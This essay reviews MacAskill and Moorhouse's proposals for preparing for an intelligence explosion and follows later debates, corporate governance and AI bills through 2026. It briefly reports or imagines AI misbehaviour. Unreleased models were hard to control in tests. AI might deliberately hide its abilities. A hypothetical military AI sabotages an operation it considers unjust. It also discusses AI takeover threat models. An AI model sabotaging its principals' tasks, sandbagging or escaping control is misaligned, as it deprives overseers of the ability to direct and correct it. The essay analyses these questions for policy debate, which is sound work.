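Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows which side will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty a veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. In their example, the United States and China promise that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that each side would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything.

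That depends on how much a side values each additional share. Economists often assume diminishing returns, meaning that the first tenth of the world's resources is worth more to its owner than the last tenth. A simple way to represent this is to set the value of a share equal to its square root. The table compares a fair bargain with a winner-takes-all race between a weaker side, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, and a stronger side, with an 80 per cent chance.

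| | Square-root value: bargain | Square-root value: race | Linear value: bargain | Linear value: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker side | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Stronger side | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both sides gain from the bargain if returns diminish, but the stronger side, the one that has to be persuaded, gains much less. Neither side gains anything if value is linear.

The two sides can still reach a deal if both are somewhat overconfident. If each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, each would settle for 36 per cent of the total (the square of 0.6). If each thinks it has a 75 per cent chance, each wants at least 56 per cent, and no division will satisfy both. If the value to each side were linear in its share, any shared overconfidence would prevent a deal.

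Ordinary people seem to be more cautious than a square-root value function implies. That function scores 0.5 on the standard index of risk aversion, while the US government's guidelines for cost-benefit analysis, cited in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use 1.4. But figures like 1.4 describe how people decide about their own incomes. A leader who wants to spread an ideology as widely as possible might value the last tenth of the world as much as the first. Such a leader would be the hardest to bargain with and the most dangerous if they won.

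The winner would also have to keep its promise to share, but once it has superintelligence, it has no incentive to do so and could safely break the promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could help, for instance through automated armies that verifiably cannot violate a treaty, but they concede that credible commitments would be very hard to make. The two sides would also need to strike the bargain before either wins, while the technology to enforce it may not exist until afterwards.

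The same reasoning applies within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain from such control, those people will have more reason and more power to resist limits on it.

### Does AI takeover outweigh everything else?

One critic of "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" objected in 2025 that nearly all of its argument assumes humans stay in charge. He argued that nobody has shown superintelligence can be aligned, even in principle, so AI takeover is the default outcome and matters more than every other challenge. He put the probability of takeover at about 90 per cent and wanted a global moratorium.

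Moorhouse replied that a problem that could ruin everything else does not necessarily deserve all the effort. If one person puts the chance of takeover at 60 per cent and another at 1 per cent, work to prevent it is 60 times as important to the first person as to the second. Work on other challenges is useful only if there is no takeover, so it is about 0.4 times (40/99) as important to the first person as to the second. This assumes that both kinds of work are equally neglected and equally likely to succeed.

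So even someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60 per cent should value the other work two-thirds as highly as work on takeover, which supports Moorhouse's point. But someone who puts it at 1 per cent should value the other work 99 times as highly, so the two would spend a budget very differently. At the critic's 90 per cent, the other work is worth only a ninth as much as work on takeover.

Moorhouse also compared takeover to a car crash on the way to a wedding. A crash would ruin all the preparations, but that does not justify spending the whole budget on car safety. The critic replied that a better comparison would be the bride or groom joining a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list considered a death trap. He added that if takeover can be prevented only by not building superintelligence, work on how to live with superintelligence is wasted. That may be true of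 work on problems such as settling other stars, but not of work on power grabs, which might need only AI of intermediate ability.

MacAskill made a similar argument later in 2025, in the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone and that governments must enforce a worldwide halt. MacAskill thought a halt very unlikely. He argued that a badly designed one could let developers who were behind catch up, leaving more competitors if development resumed. He preferred to pursue many technical and political measures at once, and he wanted measures against AI takeover to avoid making human coups more likely. One opponent asked how a collection of smaller steps could produce either decades of delay or a superintelligence that does not kill people.

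### One project or several

Efforts to reduce the two dangers conflict most directly over how many organisations should build AGI. Some people want to merge the competing projects into one, so that nobody has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this could increase the risk of human concentration of power. The leaders of a merged project would have the exclusive access that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about, and outsiders would have no comparable system with which to detect or resist a power grab.

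*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does not say which choice is better. The answer depends partly on the probabilities in Moorhouse's example. Someone who thinks takeover is 60 per cent likely has much more reason to accept a merger than someone who thinks it is 1 per cent likely. The answer also depends on how many people inside the project could refuse an order, and on whether anyone outside could find out what its members were doing.

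By late 2026, a version of this dilemma had arisen inside individual companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

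Keeping a dangerous model away from the public is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it also brings us closer to the narrowest of MacAskill and Moorhouse's possibilities, in which only insiders have the best AI. Insiders already have a considerable advantage. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

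None of the sources described a coup plot, and the unreleased models were not yet superintelligent. The models had also been hard or impossible to control in internal tests, which would make them unreliable for carrying out a coup but adds to the risk of AI takeover. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

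A few people also hold formal control of these companies. Before Anthropic went public, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported a plan to give the co-founders joint control of most corporate votes. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the resulting structure, which has five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, one share held through the founders' own holding company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The founders can give away most of their wealth without losing that vote. It lapses if the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

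OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the company's board through a special Class N share. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, objects that the foundation would keep this control even if it sold its entire 26 per cent stake. The foundation gave out about $41 million in grants in 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have for years held a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each.

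These arrangements can protect a company from investors who want profits at the expense of safety. They also leave outside shareholders with little power to remove leaders who are themselves the problem. Controlling a company still gives someone far less power than controlling a country, and governments can regulate or prosecute all three. But shareholder votes do not determine who inside a company may use its strongest unreleased model, or for what.

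## From the recommendations of 2025 to the proposals of 2026

Some of the recommendations in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would limit what people can do with the most advanced AI, and others would help everyone else keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that an intelligence explosion may never come, but think most of the preparation would have little downside if it proved unnecessary. They compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door.

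### Better advice and an agreed alarm

Companies choose which AI products to fund, so people can partly influence which arrive first. MacAskill and Moorhouse want tools for reasoning to arrive early, such as assistants that check claims during a conversation, better AI forecasters, and tutors that keep politicians informed. These tools would improve as the underlying models improved. Even a few months' head start could matter, because AI could do so much work in that time.

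They cite an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which short conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent. The effect lasted a couple of months. This is good evidence that a chatbot can weaken false beliefs when the facts are settled, but ministers mostly face questions where the facts are still in dispute.

Officials also need permission to use the tools. In 2025, British and American civil servants who handled sensitive matters could not easily use the strongest public models. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommended that governments revise or waive the rules restricting this use, agree confidentiality terms with developers, and start training staff.

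Politicians may also fail to notice that anything unusual has begun, since each advance can look modest. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, a measurable threshold that marks the start of the intelligence explosion. Their example is when AI has automated 50 per cent of the labour of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for August 2026 measures the share of work that AI completed at one company with only high-level supervision, so it does not mean that AI is halfway to a threshold defined for a whole profession.

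The 50 per cent threshold would need a careful definition. Researchers stop doing the tasks that AI takes over and find new work, so AI's share depends on whether one counts today's tasks or those of five years ago. The threshold would give fairly early warning, because research would go only twice as fast if AI did half the work instantly and left the other half untouched.

### Limits on those in charge

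MacAskill and Moorhouse want model specifications, the developers' written descriptions of how their AI should behave, to require AI to refuse to help with extreme power-seeking, even when it is legal. Such refusals would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers and officials used to provide. Deciding what counts as extreme power-seeking is hard. For example, an AI system might be told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and somebody has to decide beforehand how sure it must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. If outsiders could verify that a model follows its specification, rival countries could also better judge how threatening the model was.

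A model's refusal doesn't protect anyone from the people who can retrain it, so it also matters who those people are. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that investors, customers, journalists and voters will favour the more responsible companies and politicians. They think machine-learning researchers also have major influence, because they can choose where to work. Researchers could form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for any company or government that crossed certain red lines. They would have to do this soon, because they lose this influence once AI can do their jobs.

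Another recommendation is to spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and to keep frontier AI available to many parties. No single government could then easily build the strongest systems alone or shut everyone else out.

### Early rules for digital minds and space

AI systems that can own property, make contracts and sue have peaceful ways to get what they want, and so less reason to seize power. They might also deserve such rights for their own sake. But rights also give AI systems power, and some human rights make no sense for beings that can copy themselves. If every copy had a vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would control elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore mainly call for research. They also suggest minimum standards, for instance that a sentient AI system must be able to express its interests and refuse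 a task for good reasons.

Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country that built industry elsewhere in the Solar System could outgrow every other country without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest bans on claiming resources in space, or a rule that claims need approval from the United Nations. Such rules could take effect only once an intelligence explosion began or the space economy reached 1 per cent of Earth's. If seizing resources were clearly illegal, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could.

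### Three ways to slow down

More time would help with almost every challenge, and MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three ways to gain it. One is for a leading power, such as the United States with its allies, to get far enough ahead that it could slow down safely during the fastest stage. A country with a two-year lead can spend six months on testing, which a two-month lead would not allow. The leading power might keep its lead by agreement if it credibly promised to share power and benefits, as in the bargain between countries that do not know who will win. This approach conflicts with their worry about concentration of power, because a lead long enough to slow down in may also be long enough to dominate everyone else. GovAI warned in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones.

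Governments could also require developers to test models for alignment and dangerous abilities before release. Such rules are sensible anyway, and they would slow the fastest development. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the rules would probably need international agreement, since otherwise they would favor countries that ignored them.

The strangest suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion earlier so that it is less steep. Suppose, for illustration, that AI algorithms can become 10,000 times more efficient before they reach a limit. If human researchers find the first hundredfold gain, automated researchers have only another hundredfold to find. The software feedback loop then runs for half as many doublings before a shortage of hardware stops it.

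In 2025 comments on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Greg Colbourn, who put the chance of AI takeover at about 90 per cent, called an earlier start to the explosion reckless because nobody knows at what point AI begins to improve itself without help. Moorhouse agreed that this point is poorly understood, and that it would be reckless to hasten a software-driven explosion or make it more likely. He wanted more investment in measuring how close that point was. Moorhouse thereby conceded most of the case for an earlier start, since the only example he and MacAskill offer is faster progress in algorithms, which could easily bring a software-driven explosion closer.

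Colbourn also complained that the paper never mentions a pause or moratorium. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill should perhaps have stressed that pausing was an option, though he and Colbourn probably disagreed about how feasible and useful it would be. Colbourn thought plans triggered by a threshold could start too late, after a dangerous system had escaped. Moorhouse agreed that this could happen with AI that deliberately hides its abilities, but said most of the plans he had in mind addressed other problems.

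### A convention within a month

In January 2026, ten months after "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", MacAskill published a plan built around a pause. It appeared in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series*, a collection of research on whether governments should develop AGI together.

The plan starts with a threshold, and a panel of leading experts would judge when the world had crossed it, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. MacAskill wants the threshold to be early enough that AI takeover is not yet a serious risk and no country is far more powerful than the rest, but late enough that politicians can see what is coming and AI can help them deliberate.

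The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month once the panel gave its verdict. During that month it would host a convention. Any country could send delegates if it verifiably paused its own frontier development and refrained from aggression such as stealing the files that contain a trained model. MacAskill expects the United States would still make most of the decisions, much as it wrote most of the United Nations Charter.

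The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, spending on safety, and who may have superintelligence. They would also negotiate over new weapons, resources in space and the oceans, rights for digital beings, and ways to preserve democracy and ordinary people's economic power once human labour, including the work of soldiers and police, is obsolete.

A month is very little time for this. Delegates in San Francisco needed two months to finish the United Nations Charter in 1945, though the great powers had prepared a draft the year before. The convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 sat for almost four months and had only one country to organise. MacAskill replies that AI would help, that delegates could extend the convention, and that a known future date would encourage others to do most of the drafting beforehand. The last reply is the most convincing, but it means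 most of the drafting would have to begin long before the threshold. He regards writing the rules straight away as the strongest alternative to his plan.

MacAskill gives several reasons why the leading country might pause. A pause would make rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first. Its politicians are already in power, so they have reason to fear an upheaval that might remove them. And if its lead is much longer than a month, it would lose little by pausing. But a shorter lead gives a country more reason to want a deal and also more to lose by pausing.

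Enforcement would be harder still, because the United States might soon be strong enough to ignore whatever it had signed. MacAskill suggests requiring all further development to take place in an international project. One reader also pointed out that some governments might promise a great deal because they did not believe an intelligence explosion would ever come, and would have little reason to keep those promises if it did. Forethought says it is unclear whether enforcement and the technical details would work, and does not currently plan to continue this line of research.

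The people most afraid of AI takeover want a much longer halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while letting people keep the safe AI they already have. MacAskill's halt, by contrast, would end after a month unless the delegates extended it.

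### What kind of character AI should have

By March 2026 MacAskill had made the behaviour of AI systems central to his agenda. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that deciding how obedient, honest or altruistic AI should be is among the most valuable work anyone can do now. AI systems may one day receive orders like those given to a Soviet special forces unit during the coup of 1991. MacAskill and Davidson recall that the unit's commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building, after which the coup collapsed.

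In one of their examples, a general tells the AI that manages a new regiment to make the regiment's AI systems loyal only to him and able to break the law. An AI that obeys the law but has no rule against building lawless AI does as he asks. A different AI recognises the coup attempt, refuses and reports him. In another example, a military AI sabotages an operation it reasonably considers unjust, and the government replaces it with a competitor's model that simply follows instructions. So an AI that acts on its conscience too freely may be removed from a role where its conscience could have helped.

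MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that competition will decide all this anyway. Customers want helpful AI and armies want obedient AI, and a determined user can often retrain a model, trick it or split a forbidden job into harmless pieces. They answer that competition leaves companies some freedom, and that early choices shape what the public comes to expect. Their best point is that almost no customer chooses a chatbot for how it would act in a rare event such as a constitutional crisis, so a company can build in good behaviour there without losing much business. This works less well for military AI, because an army would want to know how the AI would act in such a crisis before buying it.

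### Eight projects and a lawsuit

Three days after that paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse published *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness*. Forethought's newsletter version, *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, ranks eight projects roughly by how excited they are about each. The first is an independent organisation that would test the character of AI models and check them against their published specifications. The second is AI that can do strategic and philosophical research, which they hope to bring forward by three to six months with better training data and tests. Other projects would detect hidden loyalties in AI models, build tools for reasoning and negotiation, and set up an institute for space governance.

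One project missing from the recommendations of 2025 was an independent body that would make deals with AI systems that have the wrong goals but are still too weak to take over. It would reward them for admitting that their goals are wrong and for helping with alignment, and would hold the reward money in trust. It would have to keep every promise it made to an AI system, since its offers would otherwise be worthless.

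The researchers' union reappears as the last proposal, now called a "coalition of concerned ML scientists". Members might agree to join a government AI project only if outsiders could verify that its AI had to follow US law and refuse to help with blatant power grabs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers pledge individually, which could keep the coalition from violating antitrust laws against collusion between competitors.

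In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under that law, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The suit concerns companies, so it would not settle whether employees may act together. But it shows that any voluntary slowdown among competitors carries a legal risk, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does not discuss.

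### Rules at OpenAI and in Congress

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its model specification around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model subject to both. This could restrain a user who wants help with a power grab, but it offers much less protection against OpenAI's own leaders, who set the boundaries.

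MacAskill and Moorhouse had asked above all for guidance on unusual, high-stakes cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and teach a model little about difficult cases. Anthropic's equivalent, its constitution for Claude, has a passage on preserving important societal structures, which Forethought cites as an example of a rule against helping with illegitimate seizures of power.

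The proposals in Congress in late 2026 resemble the recommendation to slow development through testing rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
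| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes further than MacAskill and Moorhouse did. It would let the government limit how fast a company's AI gains capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is equivalent to 15 years of technological change if progress is ten times as fast as in the past century.

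It is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. The original FRONTIER Act had several in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

International efforts remain much vaguer. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That month, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that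 the agreement has no deadlines or common risk limits and that neither the United States nor China signed it. MacAskill's convention would depend on both countries.

### Who took up the report

These laws and declarations overlap with MacAskill and Moorhouse's ideas, but that is weak evidence of influence, because many others were asking for similar things. A GovAI publication whose authors included Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI urged policymakers to set a speed limit on capabilities, place auditors inside AI companies and prepare international agreements on pace. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND that would have the United States keep several options open, from a verifiable global halt to leading AI development and suppressing rivals. RAND also recommends better information for decision-makers and emergency plans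 drawn up in advance.

Most of the documented attention came from people close to the authors. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated the report at length. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, a favourable summary, calls it thoughtful and persuasive, though the summary's author also hoped that Forethought would hire him. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded according to his Forethought profile, interviewed him about the report in 2025 and about Forethought's later work in 2026.

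The paper on AI character reached a wider audience. Davidson discussed it with Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law in Lawfare's *Tom Davidson on the Importance of AI Character*, a podcast for listeners interested in law and national security. They talked about democratic government, military conflict and who should choose the default values of AI systems.
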